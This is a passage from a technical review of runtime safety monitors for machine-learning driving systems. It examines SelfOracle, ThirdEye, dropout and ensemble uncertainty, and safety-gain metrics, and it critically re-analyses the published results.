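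Whether any of these rates is acceptable depends on what the car does after an alarm, which precision and recall don't measure.

### Scoring the whole car

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that compare a system with and without its monitor. *Safety gain* (SG) is the amount of hazard the monitor removes, *residual hazard* (RH) is the amount that remains, and *availability cost* (AC) is how much of its task the system can no longer do.

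In the formulas, f is the model that interprets the sensor data, m is the monitor, and f* is an ideal model that makes no errors. S is the safety return, the sum of safety scores from the next moment to the end of the drive. M is the corresponding sum for progress on the journey.

SG = average of [S(f with m) − S(f)]

RH = average of [S(f*) − S(f with m)]

AC = average of [M(f) − M(f with m)]

In theory, the average covers every situation the car should handle, weighted by how often each occurs. Since no one can list all of these situations, evaluators average over a labelled test set. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the car without a monitor, so their sum should be the same for every monitor on the same test.

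If every missed error scores 0 for safety and everything else scores 1, the measures can be computed by counting frames. Suppose 100 of 1,000 frames contain an error, and the monitor catches 70 of them but raises 90 false alarms. Safety gain is then 0.07, residual hazard 0.03 and availability cost 0.09. Recall is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.03), or 70%. The framework is more useful when S and M describe what happens to the car.

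Guerin and colleagues tested a runtime monitor in the CARLA driving simulator, using a scene in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car's emergency braking system relied on an object detector to find the pedestrian. The monitor raised an alarm, which stopped the car, when image contrast was too low or when detected objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible. It did not use model confidence. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing parts of the image.

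| What counts as a hazard | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error by the object detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision with the pedestrian | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When scored on detector errors, the monitor caught about 76% of the hazards and raised false alarms on only about 9% of the error-free frames. It did worse when scored on collisions, preventing only about four out of eight, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. The loss was so large because a single false alarm ended the run, and few runs could get through 220 frames without one. The test exaggerates the lost driving time because the car never starts again, but it also favours the monitor because the car stops instantly.

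A false alarm can also make a system less safe. In another test, a monitor could reject landing zones for a drone making an emergency landing. Rejecting a good zone sometimes left the drone with only worse ones. The safety gain was 0.805 when the researchers judged each candidate zone separately, but 0.108 when they judged the zone where the drone landed.

Guerin and colleagues add that such scores apply only to the model and conditions tested, so engineers cannot assume they still hold after retraining the model.

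### Any missed object or a dangerous one

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) used the same framework to score a monitor based on fuzzy rules, which sort driving conditions into overlapping groups. The monitor uses the weather, road type, time of day and image properties such as brightness to predict whether an object detector will miss something. The researchers trained it on 6,127 images from BDD100k, a collection of real road images, and set aside another 2,626 for validation.

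They scored the monitor in two ways. A *misperception* was any object that the detector missed. A *hazardous misperception* was a missed stationary car in the area ahead, where the error could cause a rear-end collision. They compared the fuzzy monitor with several other methods, including random alarms:

| Monitor | Any: SG | Any: RH | Any: AC | Hazardous: SG | Hazardous: RH | Hazardous: AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
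| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

The fuzzy monitor had the lowest safety gain on both tests, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that it increased safety more than the alternatives. The results do support the abstract's other claim, that the monitor preserved availability, but it did so by rarely raising an alarm.

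If its rates refer to all 2,626 validation images, the fuzzy monitor raised 84 alarms. The detector had missed something in 46 of those images and in 1,042 others, so the monitor's recall was about 4%. Its alarms were somewhat informative, since 55% of them were correct, while only 41% of all the images contained a miss. But it flagged none of the about 13 hazardous misses. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the monitor could add little safety because they had already excluded conditions in which the detector was unreliable. That is plausible for hazardous misses, which were rare, but not for misses in general.

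The neural network caught about 11 of the 13 hazardous misses (about 85%), but it raised an alarm on 77% of the images. Random alarms at that rate would catch about ten on average. Thirteen misses are too few to rank the monitors reliably. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but for misperceptions of any kind the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47. This suggests that the researchers did not score all the monitors on the same basis.

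Even the hazardous misses might not have led to a crash. In the scenario that Salvi and colleagues use, the car's tracking software loses a vehicle only after nine consecutive misses, and a crash requires five more. A test on single images cannot show whether a miss would last 14 frames.

### What each kind of test can show

Replaying recordings takes few resources and can measure how often a monitor raises an alarm in ordinary traffic, but it cannot show whether the alarm would have prevented a crash. In SelfOracle's evaluation, the driving models crashed in a simulator, and the researchers then ran the monitor on the recorded images. This can show that alarms came before crashes, but it does not test a fallback. Ferreira and colleagues cite research in which simulation revealed safety violations that offline tests had missed.

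Adding bad weather or faults produces failures that are rare in ordinary driving, but it can make lead times look better than they are. In the SelfOracle tests, the weather grew worse and then better over 60 seconds. The monitor's PR-AUC fell only slightly as the required lead time increased to about six seconds. Stocco and colleagues warn that this may be partly because the weather worsened gradually, so there were signs of trouble long before the crash. A sudden hazard would not give these early signs. Grewal and colleagues also tested deliberately flawed driving models in sunny weather, which produces crashes in familiar scenes.

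In closed-loop simulation, researchers can run the same scene with and without a monitor that controls a fallback, and measure how many crashes the monitor prevents. However, precision measured this way doesn't carry over to the road, because simulated images differ from real ones and the researchers' choice of scenarios determines how common danger is. A better estimate of precision on the road would combine recall from simulation with a false-alarm rate from road recordings and a realistic frequency of danger. It would still assume that the monitor detects simulated and real dangers equally well.

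Road data can provide the real false-alarm rate but contain few dangerous situations. If one second in 10,000 were dangerous, collecting 30 dangerous seconds would take about 83 hours of driving. At one in 10 million, it would take about 83,000 hours. The correct output is often unknown while the car is driving, so researchers must record the data and label them later. If a safety driver takes over after an alarm, the labellers must also estimate whether the car would have crashed, for example by simulating what it would have done next.

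## Simulator experiments on camera images and attention maps

SelfOracle's 77% recall comes from a simulator in which a car drives alone around three tracks as the weather worsens and improves. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues presented the experiment in 2020 at ICSE, a software engineering conference, and later studies have reused its simulator, recordings and method of setting a threshold. Searches of the published literature found no driving monitor called SafeOracle, but SelfOracle fits the description.

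### From a camera image to an alarm

SelfOracle uses only the image from the car's central camera. Its autoencoder rebuilds the image from a short list of numbers called the code. In the version that produced the 77% result, the code has two numbers. Two numbers are too few to describe images in general, so the autoencoder accurately rebuilds only images like those it trained on, which showed ordinary driving in sunshine. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixel values.

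The fitted gamma curve turns an accepted false-alarm rate ε into a threshold θ. F(θ) is the share of normal errors that the curve places below θ, so the threshold is the point where F(θ) = 1 − ε. For a false-alarm rate of one frame in a thousand, ε is 0.001 and F(θ) is 0.999. With the published curve, θ is then about 0.076, twice the average error of 0.038. This false-alarm target is too strict to be useful, since in the experiments the monitor raised almost no alarms, right or wrong, at targets below 1%.

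They fit a gamma curve because if each pixel's error follows a normal distribution, the sum of the squared errors follows a gamma distribution. The fitted shape of 15 suggests that this is only a rough guide. Thirty independent errors of equal size would produce that shape, but a camera image has thousands of pixels. Errors in different pixels must therefore rise and fall together, probably because some stretches of track are harder to reconstruct than others. The curve is better treated as an approximation to check for each autoencoder.

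SelfOracle averages the error over the last few frames before comparing it with the threshold, so that a single odd frame doesn't stop the car. For example, the threshold for a 1% target is 0.065. If the average covers ten frames, and nine have the usual error of 0.038 while one has 0.20, the average is 0.054 and the monitor raises no alarm. If a second frame also has an error of 0.20, the average rises to 0.070 and triggers an alarm. At 10 to 13 frames a second, averaging shortens the lead time by a fraction of a second.

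### Seventy-two drives

The Udacity simulator is an open-source program built on a game engine. Its three tracks, Lake, Jungle and Mountain, are closed loops. The researchers drove ten laps of each, in both directions, at up to 30 miles an hour (48 km/h), and recorded 124,638 images with the matching steering angles. They used these to train three driving models, Epoch, Chauffeur and NVIDIA's DAVE-2. All three learn to turn camera images into a steering angle by imitating the recorded driver. Chauffeur also uses what it extracted from the previous 100 images. The researchers trained the models until they could drive several laps in sunshine without a misbehaviour.

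Each model then drove two laps of each track in eight conditions, for a total of 72 drives. One condition was the familiar sunshine. Four added rain, snow, fog or a day-night cycle, and three combined the day-night cycle with rain, snow or fog. The simulated rain ranged from 100 to 10,000 particles a second.

The recordings contain 778,592 images, 656,160 of them from the seven changed conditions. The dataset includes 765 collisions and road departures, or about one for every 858 images from the changed conditions, which is one every 66 to 86 seconds. That rate would be unacceptable on a real road, but it gives researchers enough failures to count, whereas public collections of real driving images often contain none. The recordings and their labels are public.

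### Results by reconstruction method

The researchers compared five ways of rebuilding an image, four of them autoencoders. The simple autoencoder has one hidden layer and the deep one has five layers. The convolutional autoencoder processes the image in small patches. The variational autoencoder learns a probability distribution over codes, so similar images get similar codes. The fifth method, a recurrent network (LSTM), predicts the current frame from earlier ones. The table gives the results for all three driving models at a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

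| Monitor | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate, changed conditions | False-alarm rate, sunshine | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational | 77% | 28% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 0.320 |
| Simple | 72% | 30% | 10.6% | 5.2% | 0.312 |
| Deep | 56% | 30% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 0.301 |
| Recurrent | 10% | 32% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.329 |
| Convolutional | 4% | 19% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 0.255 |
| DeepRoad | 33% | 12% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 0.159 |

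The recurrent network has the best PR-AUC but catches only a tenth of the dangers. It ranks windows about as well as the variational autoencoder, so the problem is its threshold. The target was a 5% false-alarm rate in sunshine, but the network raised no false alarms there, so the threshold set from the gamma curve was far too high. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues cite the low false-alarm rates in sunshine as evidence that the curve fits. That claim holds for the variational, simple and deep autoencoders, but not for the other two models.

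The simple autoencoder comes close to the best result with a much simpler network. The variational autoencoder caught 24 more dangers but also raised 129 more false alarms. Its 77% recall is the highest among four autoencoders and a recurrent network, each tested at two thresholds on one set of drives, so its recall might be somewhat lower on a new set.

DeepRoad, the baseline, checks whether a driving image is a valid input. It runs the image through a network trained on ordinary photographs, reduces the result to three numbers and measures the distance to the nearest training images. Its code was not public, so the researchers wrote their own version, with 3,000 reference images instead of the original 600. This version took about 45 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 3 for the autoencoders. The 2019 preprint by Stocco, Calzana and colleagues describes SelfOracle's advantage as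 "a factor almost equal to 3", a phrase missing from the conference version. SelfOracle had 405 hits to DeepRoad's 172 at the 5% target, or 2.4 times as many, and 2.7 times as many at 1%. The preprint also reports a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving alongside the 77%, but its results show 4.6% at that setting.

SelfOracle's 77% detection rate and the phrase "up to six seconds in advance" come from separate analyses. The 77% is based on alarms raised at least 50 frames before the misbehaviour. The six seconds come from tracking PR-AUC as the required gap grew to 60 frames, which last six seconds at ten frames a second but only 4.6 seconds at 13. The experiment therefore did not establish that SelfOracle catches 77% of misbehaviours six seconds ahead.

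### A confidence score that never reads the driving model

SelfOracle computes its reconstruction error without any input from the driving model. It therefore gives the same image the same score whether DAVE-2 or Chauffeur is driving, even if one is about to steer off the road and the other is not. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues call this error a black-box confidence score for the driving model, but that interpretation assumes that the model gets worse as images become less familiar.

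SelfOracle's alarms followed the weather, which was the same for all three driving models. In the changed conditions, about one window in 19 was dangerous with Epoch driving, one in 23 with DAVE-2 and only one in 69 with Chauffeur. A score that tracked how often each model got into danger should have produced far fewer alarms for Chauffeur. If the windows missing from the published counts are repeated false alarms, SelfOracle raised an alarm in 48% of normal windows with Epoch, 54% with DAVE-2 and 55% with Chauffeur. Precision was about 33% for the two weaker models and 20% for Chauffeur, the best of the three.

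Random alarms at the overall rate of 53% would catch 53% of the dangers, which makes the monitor's 77% recall look much less impressive. The published ROC-AUC of 0.924 conflicts with the 53% rate, because a monitor with 77% recall and a 53% false-alarm rate can score at most 0.88. The two figures are consistent only if the ROC-AUC also excludes repeated alarms.

Stocco and Tonella, who developed the monitor, acknowledge in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* that an analysis of inputs alone "is immaterial to how the system is actually behaving". The monitor misses the danger if its autoencoder handles a new scene better than the driving model does, and raises a false alarm if the driving model handles the scene better.

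The driving model can affect the reconstruction error indirectly, because it controls where the car goes and therefore what the camera records next. If the car drifts towards the verge, the camera records unusual views, and the reconstruction error may rise before the car leaves the road. This signal comes late, since the car must already be driving badly.

### Retraining on false alarms

Stocco and Tonella tried to make the monitor account for the driving model's behaviour, aiming to reduce false alarms in ordinary sunshine. They trace these alarms to stretches of track that make up a small part of the training images. The autoencoder reconstructs these stretches badly, although the car drives them without trouble.

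The method needs a second measure of whether the car is driving well. One option is to use Monte Carlo dropout, running DAVE-2 128 times on the same image and measuring how much its steering angle varies. The other is to measure the car's distance from the centre of the road. If the reconstruction error is above its threshold but the second measure looks normal, the alarm is probably false, and the system saves the frame for retraining.

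In retraining, each frame gets a weight wᵢ based on its reconstruction error, and the autoencoder minimises the sum of wᵢ × errorᵢ. If the weight equals the error, a frame with five times the error of another initially contributes 25 times as much to this sum. Retraining therefore focuses on the frames that the autoencoder rebuilds worst. An earlier version of the method copied the false-alarm frames and discarded some of the others. This enlarged the training set when false alarms were common, and it harmed the reconstruction of scenes that the autoencoder already rebuilt well more than weighting does.

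With the original two-number code, retraining cut the average number of likely false alarms per track from 156 to 63 using the steering measure and to 60 using the distance from the centre. With a 16-number code and the loss designed for variational autoencoders, the average fell from 149 to 11 and 3, respectively. The cars drove the same tracks in the same sunshine before and after retraining, so these results show that the autoencoder can learn a stretch of road that has been marked as harmless, but not that it would raise fewer false alarms on a new road.

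Stocco and Tonella also tested whether the monitor still predicted misbehaviours, with DAVE-2 driving in increasingly heavy rain and alarms raised three seconds ahead. Before retraining, the two-number monitor caught 100% of misbehaviours on Lake, 61% on Mountain and 36% on Jungle, an average of 66%. Much of the improvement came from the longer code. With 16 numbers and the same loss, average recall was 88% before any retraining, and weighted retraining raised it to 95%. They conclude that two numbers are too few to hold the meaningful differences between the training images.

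After retraining, the score measures how far an image is from scenes that the car has driven successfully. This is closer to a measure of whether the model can handle a scene than of whether the scene is unusual. However, the car may have succeeded by luck. If it gets through light fog a few times without leaving the road, the monitor learns to accept light fog and may then give no warning when the car fails in it. Stocco and Tonella raise this possibility and say that it needs further study. They did not see it in their experiments, which covered only rain.

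### ThirdEye and attention maps

A monitor that reads the driving model directly might avoid some of these problems. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) builds one from *attention maps*, images that show which pixels most influence the model's output. In sunshine, DAVE-2's map has two bright clusters along the edges of the lane. In one example from shortly before the car left the road, much of the brightness had moved to the background.

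The attention maps are computed with SmoothGrad. Let f(x) be the steering angle for image x. The basic map is the derivative h(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x, which measures how much the steering angle would change if each pixel changed slightly. If raising a pixel's value by 0.01 changes the steering angle by 0.002, the pixel gets 0.2. These derivatives vary sharply between almost identical images, so SmoothGrad adds random noise to 20 copies of the image, computes a map for each and averages the maps. This takes 20 passes through the driving model per frame.

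ThirdEye then reduces each map to one number in one of three ways:

- the *average* brightness of the map;
- the *change* from the previous frame's map, averaged over all pixels;
- the *reconstruction error* of a second autoencoder, trained on attention maps from normal driving.

As in SelfOracle, the threshold comes from a gamma curve fitted to scores from normal driving, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. For each one-second window, the monitor compares either the mean or the highest score with the threshold.

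The reasoning behind the first two scores is weaker than their results. Stocco and colleagues expect attention to become scattered and dimmer when driving goes wrong, which would lower the average, but the monitor raises an alarm when the score is high. The published formula for the change score subtracts one map from the next and averages the signed differences. If one pixel goes from 0.9 to 0.1 and another from 0.1 to 0.9, the differences cancel, so attention could move from the road to the sky while the score stays at zero. The program may compute the score differently, since the paper also describes the scores as strictly positive.

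An attention map measures how sensitive a model is to each part of an image, which is not a direct measure of doubt either. A model can be very sensitive to a lane marking because the marking determines where to steer. ThirdEye treats an unusual pattern of sensitivity as a warning, and experiments are needed to test whether that pattern comes before crashes.

### ThirdEye against SelfOracle

The comparison used DAVE-2 and 349 failures from three sets of drives. The first set was the 21 DAVE-2 drives in changed conditions from the SelfOracle recordings. The second was 30 new laps with rain, fog or snow at ten strengths each, without the dark skies of the first set. In the third, 20 deliberately damaged versions of DAVE-2 drove in sunshine. The damage imitated real development mistakes, such as wrong labels in the training data or a badly chosen learning rate. The damaged versions accounted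 for about two thirds of the failures.

The damaged models leave the road even though every scene is familiar, so an image monitor has little to react to. SelfOracle's first evaluation did not test this case. The table gives recall and precision averaged over alarms one, two and three seconds ahead. For ThirdEye, it shows one of the two best settings, which uses the change score and takes the highest value in each window. For SelfOracle, it shows results with the original averaging and with the highest value.

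| Drives | ThirdEye: recall / precision | SelfOracle, highest: recall / precision | SelfOracle, average: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather and darkness | 100% / 30% | 87% / 23% | 71% / 17% |
| Milder weather | 96% / 34% | 98% / 23% | 88% / 21% |
| Damaged models in sunshine | 100% / 69% | 74% / 48% | 24% / 16% |

In milder weather the image monitor caught slightly more failures than ThirdEye but raised more false alarms. The two differed much more on the damaged models. With its original averaging, SelfOracle caught 59% of these models' failures one second ahead, 9% two seconds ahead and 3% three seconds ahead. In one case, a damaged model missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. ThirdEye's score jumped a few seconds earlier, while SelfOracle's crossed its threshold only once the car had left the road and the camera showed something new.

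Using the highest score in each window raised SelfOracle's recall on these drives to 54% three seconds ahead. Perhaps the damaged cars were already weaving and producing odd views of the road. This small change in how the monitor combines frames made more difference to SelfOracle than the choice between SelfOracle and ThirdEye made in bad weather.

ThirdEye predicted 98% of misbehaviours up to three seconds ahead, with a precision of 44%. Its claimed improvement over SelfOracle is less reliable. On the severe-weather drives, the paper reports an F3 of 33% for SelfOracle, and therefore a 142% improvement. But the printed precision of 23% and recall of 87% give F3 = 10 × 0.23 × 0.87 / (9 × 0.23 + 0.87), or about 68%. Averaging over several conditions could shift this figure a little but is unlikely to halve it. If SelfOracle's F3 is 68%, ThirdEye still does better, but its improvement on these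 drives is only about 18%, and its overall improvement falls from 49% to about 24%.

The perfect recall on damaged models has another possible explanation. Stocco and colleagues suggest that these models are uncertain all the time, which would explain why predictions were as good three seconds ahead as one. A score that stays high for the whole lap will be high before every crash. It is useful for identifying a bad model, but not for deciding when the car should brake. Counting false alarms on the safe parts of the same lap would show whether the score rises before crashes or stays high throughout. Stocco and colleagues say in one place that they counted false alarms on normal drives, with the undamaged model driving, and in another that they measured precision in the abnormal conditions. If the first is right, constant alarms while a damaged model was driving would not have counted against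 ThirdEye.

### From lane keeping to traffic

Road departures rank second in frequency and first in cost, at more than $15 billion, among the situations that lead to crashes, according to figures from the US road safety regulator cited by Stocco and colleagues. If poor visibility makes a camera-based model drift off course, an image monitor that detects the poor visibility may give the car time to slow down. The SelfOracle and ThirdEye results support this for simulated tracks.

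The simulator experiments provide very little evidence about driving in traffic, because each Udacity track has only one car. The model only steers, and a car that holds 30 miles an hour never has to decide whether to yield, overtake or brake for a queue. No pedestrian steps out from behind a van and no other driver runs a red light. The experiments therefore cannot count the dangers that leave a driving model confident for good reason, and a monitor could score 100% on these tracks while missing all such dangers.

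The design of the weather tests also creates much of the link they measure between unfamiliar images and crashes. The models drove without misbehaviour in sunshine, and the researchers then added conditions that no model had trained on, so almost every crash happened while the model was seeing unfamiliar images. The tests can fairly show whether a monitor notices unfamiliar weather in time, but not what share of ordinary crashes unfamiliarity causes. A commercial developer would train the driving model on rain and snow, and would have to train the monitor on them too to avoid constant alarms. Rain would then no longer trigger the monitor, even when it still caused a crash.

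Monitoring familiar tracks also makes the task easier. The autoencoder trained on the same three loops it later monitored, and in the retraining study each track had its own autoencoder, trained on a single lap. Such a monitor can compare a bend in the rain with the same bend in sunshine. In a city, even in good weather, most frames show an arrangement of vehicles and people that no training image contains. An autoencoder with a short code would reconstruct many of these frames badly, and one with a code long enough to reconstruct them well might do the same for dangerous scenes.

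Later tests have not settled these questions. The retraining study, ThirdEye and the 2024 comparison by Grewal, Tonella and Stocco all retested SelfOracle, but they share authors with the original paper and use the same simulator. This overlap makes the results easier to compare but weaker as independent confirmation.

Other groups have monitored different signals. *MarMot* (2023) estimates confidence from relations that should hold between several inputs. For a steering model, one relation might be that a mirrored image should produce the mirrored steering angle, and a large violation would count as low confidence. This method checks the driving model's outputs without access to its inner layers.

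*EvoEye* (2026) criticises existing learning-based monitors for observing only part of a full driving system, whose failures can arise from interactions between modules. It monitors internal signals from several modules together. It also searches for scenarios that the current monitor handles badly, instead of using a fixed list of test conditions, and updates the monitor with them. For SelfOracle, such a search would favour crashes in clear weather on familiar roads over heavy rain.

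## Simulator experiments on the driving model's own uncertainty

SelfOracle scores the camera image and ThirdEye scores the driving model's sensitivity to it, so both measure uncertainty indirectly. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles are more direct. They compute several steering angles for the same image and measure how much they differ. In the Udacity simulator, deep ensembles detected more failures than SelfOracle or ThirdEye and usually raised fewer false alarms.

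### Several steering angles for one image

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, which keeps the network from depending too heavily on a few of them. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The program passes each image through the network T times, with different units switched off each time. The average of the T steering angles becomes the command, and their variance becomes the uncertainty:

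variance = 1/τ + (average of yₜ²) − (average of yₜ)²

Here yₜ is the angle from pass t, and τ is a constant that reflects the noise expected in the data. The term 1/τ is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect which images score as more uncertain.

Suppose five passes on a sunny image of a bend give steering angles of 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 degrees. The average is 2.0 and the variance, without 1/τ, is 0.08. In heavy rain, the same bend gives −1, −1, 2, 4 and 6 degrees. The average is again 2.0, so the car would steer the same way, but the variance is 7.6, which is 95 times as large.

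A deep ensemble consists of separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five by default, each with different random starting values and a different order of training examples. In their version, every network outputs an answer μᵢ and also a variance σᵢ², its estimate of the noise in the data. The two are combined as follows:

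variance = (average of σᵢ²) + (average of μᵢ²) − (average of μᵢ)²

If five networks gave the angles above and each estimated a noise variance of 0.5, the total variance would be 0.58 in sunshine and 8.1 in rain. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found, on a toy problem with 20 training points, that this total measured uncertainty better than the spread of the answers alone. Grewal and colleagues still used the spread alone because their DAVE-2 networks output only a steering angle.

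Dropout requires training and storing only one network, while an ensemble requires several. Both need one forward pass per answer. Grewal and colleagues measured the processing time per image on a desktop processor. Ensembles took 2.5 milliseconds with five networks and 17.7 with fifty, while dropout took 13.6 milliseconds with 32 passes and 46.9 with 128. SelfOracle took 12.8 milliseconds, and ThirdEye took about a hundred times as long as the ensembles. Dropout used 635 megabytes of memory, and the fifty-network ensemble used 1.37 gigabytes.

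This overhead is small because each DAVE-2 network takes up only 4.7 megabytes and the processor ran the networks in parallel. The overhead could be prohibitive for a larger model. EnDfuser, for example, needs about 34 milliseconds per planning cycle, so five copies running one after another would produce fewer than six plans a second.

### Mutual information before a crash

Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, ran an early test of dropout on steering models in the Udacity simulator. They used 128 passes per image, and the simulated car drove at about 15 miles an hour (24 km/h). One of their networks chooses among 200 steering intervals, each a quarter of a degree wide, and assigns a probability to each, which allows finer measures of uncertainty than variance.

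The most promising measure was *mutual information*, the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the separate passes. Entropy measures how evenly probability is divided among the options. Suppose the only options are left and right. If every pass gives each option 50%, the averaged probabilities and the individual passes all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. If half the passes put all their probability on left and the other half put it all on right, the averaged probabilities still have an entropy of 1 bit but each pass has zero, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The measure therefore rises when versions of the network make conflicting predictions, which suggests epistemic uncertainty, and stays low when they all divide probability evenly among the options.

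Michelmore and colleagues report significant changes in mutual information, a measure of the model's uncertainty, up to five seconds, or about 34 metres, before crashes. They call the results preliminary. To be useful for an alarm, such changes must also be rare in safe driving.

### Ensembles against SelfOracle and ThirdEye

Grewal and colleagues tested dropout and ensembles on more than 70 recorded drives with 265 failures, taken from the three sets used earlier to compare SelfOracle and ThirdEye. They varied the dropout rate from 5% to 35%, the number of passes from 2 to 128 and the number of networks in the ensemble from 2 to 120. A dropout rate of 5% worked best, and the car could not complete a lap at rates above 40%.

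The table gives recall and precision, averaged over alarms one, two and three seconds before the failure.

| Monitor | Severe weather and darkness | Milder weather | Damaged models in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 96% / 22% | 83% / 26% | 95% / 63% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% / 42% | 89% / 91% | 92% / 100% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% / 42% | 92% / 96% | 95% / 100% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 90% / 91% | 93% / 98% |
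| SelfOracle | 95% / 72% | 84% / 44% | 57% / 65% |
| ThirdEye | 94% / 19% | 75% / 12% | 95% / 43% |

Across all three sets, the ensemble of 50 caught 94% of failures, compared with 88% for ThirdEye and 79% for SelfOracle. This matches the paper's claim of a 6–15% increase in detected failures, if the increase is in percentage points. Precision differed much more, at 96% for the ensemble, 24% for ThirdEye and 60% for SelfOracle.

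For unusual inputs, the results depend on the size of the ensemble. According to the abstract, ensembles detected most misbehaviours without false alarms, even with relatively few networks. In severe weather, however, more than half the alarms from 5 or 10 networks were false, and SelfOracle had a higher F3 score (92% against 87%). The largest ensemble did better, perhaps because a small ensemble gives a noisy estimate of the variance. If the networks' predictions are normally distributed, the estimate's typical error is about 71% of the true variance with five networks and 20% with fifty.

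Going from 32 to 128 passes did not improve dropout's low precision, so noise doesn't explain it. A likelier reason is that all the passes share one set of trained weights, while each ensemble member learns its own. Overall, dropout's F3 score did not differ significantly from that of SelfOracle, an autoencoder that doesn't use the driving model. Running the driving model 32 times per image therefore improved little on SelfOracle, except on the drives with damaged models.

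On those drives, ensembles had high recall and almost no false alarms. SelfOracle missed over 40% of the failures, and ThirdEye matched the ensembles' recall but had less than half their precision.

Recall fell for every monitor as the required lead time grew:

| Lead time | Dropout, 32 passes | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 10 | Ensemble of 50 | SelfOracle | ThirdEye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
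| 1 second | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 93% |
| 2 seconds | 95% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 79% | 89% |
| 3 seconds | 83% | 84% | 88% | 84% | 64% | 82% |

An alarm one second before a failure may come too late for the car to stop. At 30 miles an hour, the car covers about 13 metres in that second, but it needs about 16 metres to stop if it brakes hard after a quarter-second delay. Three seconds would be enough, but that far ahead the ensemble of 50 caught only slightly more failures than ThirdEye.

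The drop was steepest in milder weather, where the ensemble of 50 caught every failure one second ahead but only 70% three seconds ahead. In severe weather, it caught every failure at all three lead times. Perhaps its uncertainty stayed high throughout the severe weather, as ThirdEye's score may have with the damaged models.

### The evidence on false alarms

Ensembles worked well at every target false-alarm rate from 5% down to one in 100,000, while dropout worked well at 5% and 1% but got worse at stricter targets. The results above use the best threshold for each monitor. The researchers also chose the best of 63 dropout configurations and the best of 30 ensembles using the same failures on which they report results, but they tested only one configuration each of SelfOracle and ThirdEye. The ensembles' lead would therefore probably be smaller on new drives.

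The paper is also inconsistent about where it counts false alarms. It describes counting them on sunny drives, but later says it measured precision in the abnormal conditions. It lists only one sunny drive for each set, and also uses that drive to set the thresholds. If the false alarms come from those same drives, a strict threshold makes a low count almost certain.

Grewal and colleagues trained new copies of DAVE-2 to compute the uncertainty scores, and kept only those that could drive several laps in sunshine without a failure. Other copies had driven the recorded laps, including those with crashes. For the drives with damaged models, the scores therefore seem to come from undamaged networks processing the images recorded while a damaged one drove.

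The ensemble therefore checks the damaged model's driving without measuring that model's own uncertainty. If the damage came from wrong labels in the training data, an ensemble trained on the same labels could miss it, because its members could agree on the wrong steering angle. The experiments that found 92–95% recall on damaged models did not test that case.

Outside the Udacity simulator, *Centaur* (2025) compared how well several uncertainty measures identified the frames in the navtest benchmark on which Hydra-MDP, an end-to-end planner, would fail. The best measure caught 62.8% of the failures. The test classifies single frames, so this figure is not directly comparable with the share of road departures that an ensemble caught.

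The evidence for confidence alarms is therefore strongest for lane keeping on familiar tracks in weather absent from training, with a warning one or two seconds before the car leaves the road. The ensemble results for damaged models also support an alarm based on separate, undamaged networks, but this means installing more driving models.

### Mirrored images as a check

MarMot also compares several outputs, but it changes the image rather than the network. It checks rules called *metamorphic relations*. Under the mirroring rule, the steering angles for an image and its mirror image should add up to about zero. If the original image gives 4 degrees to the right and the mirrored one gives 3.8 degrees to the left, the violation is 0.2 degrees. If fog makes the mirrored image give 1 degree to the right instead, the violation is 5 degrees.

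This check needs only one extra pass per image. Training on mirrored images with the steering angle multiplied by −1, as Michelmore and colleagues did, can also teach a model the rule. A network trained this way should obey the rule on familiar roads, so a large violation suggests that its training does not extend to the current scene.

However, a model can satisfy the rule and still be wrong. If it fails to detect a stationary lorry in both images and steers straight ahead, the violation is zero. The rule can also flag correct steering. A mirrored street with right-hand traffic shows cars driving on the left, and a model trained only for right-hand traffic may reasonably steer towards the other lane. The empty Udacity tracks avoid that problem. Grewal and colleagues mention metamorphic monitoring as related work but did not test it, so their results don't show how it compares with ensembles.

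### Confidence in a command and the chance of staying safe

Ensembles, dropout and mirrored images all test how stable a steering command is. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, define this separately from safety:

- *Decision confidence* is the probability that a randomly drawn version of the network steers within a set distance of the chosen command.
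- *Probabilistic safety* is the probability that the car stays in a safe state at every step up to a set time.

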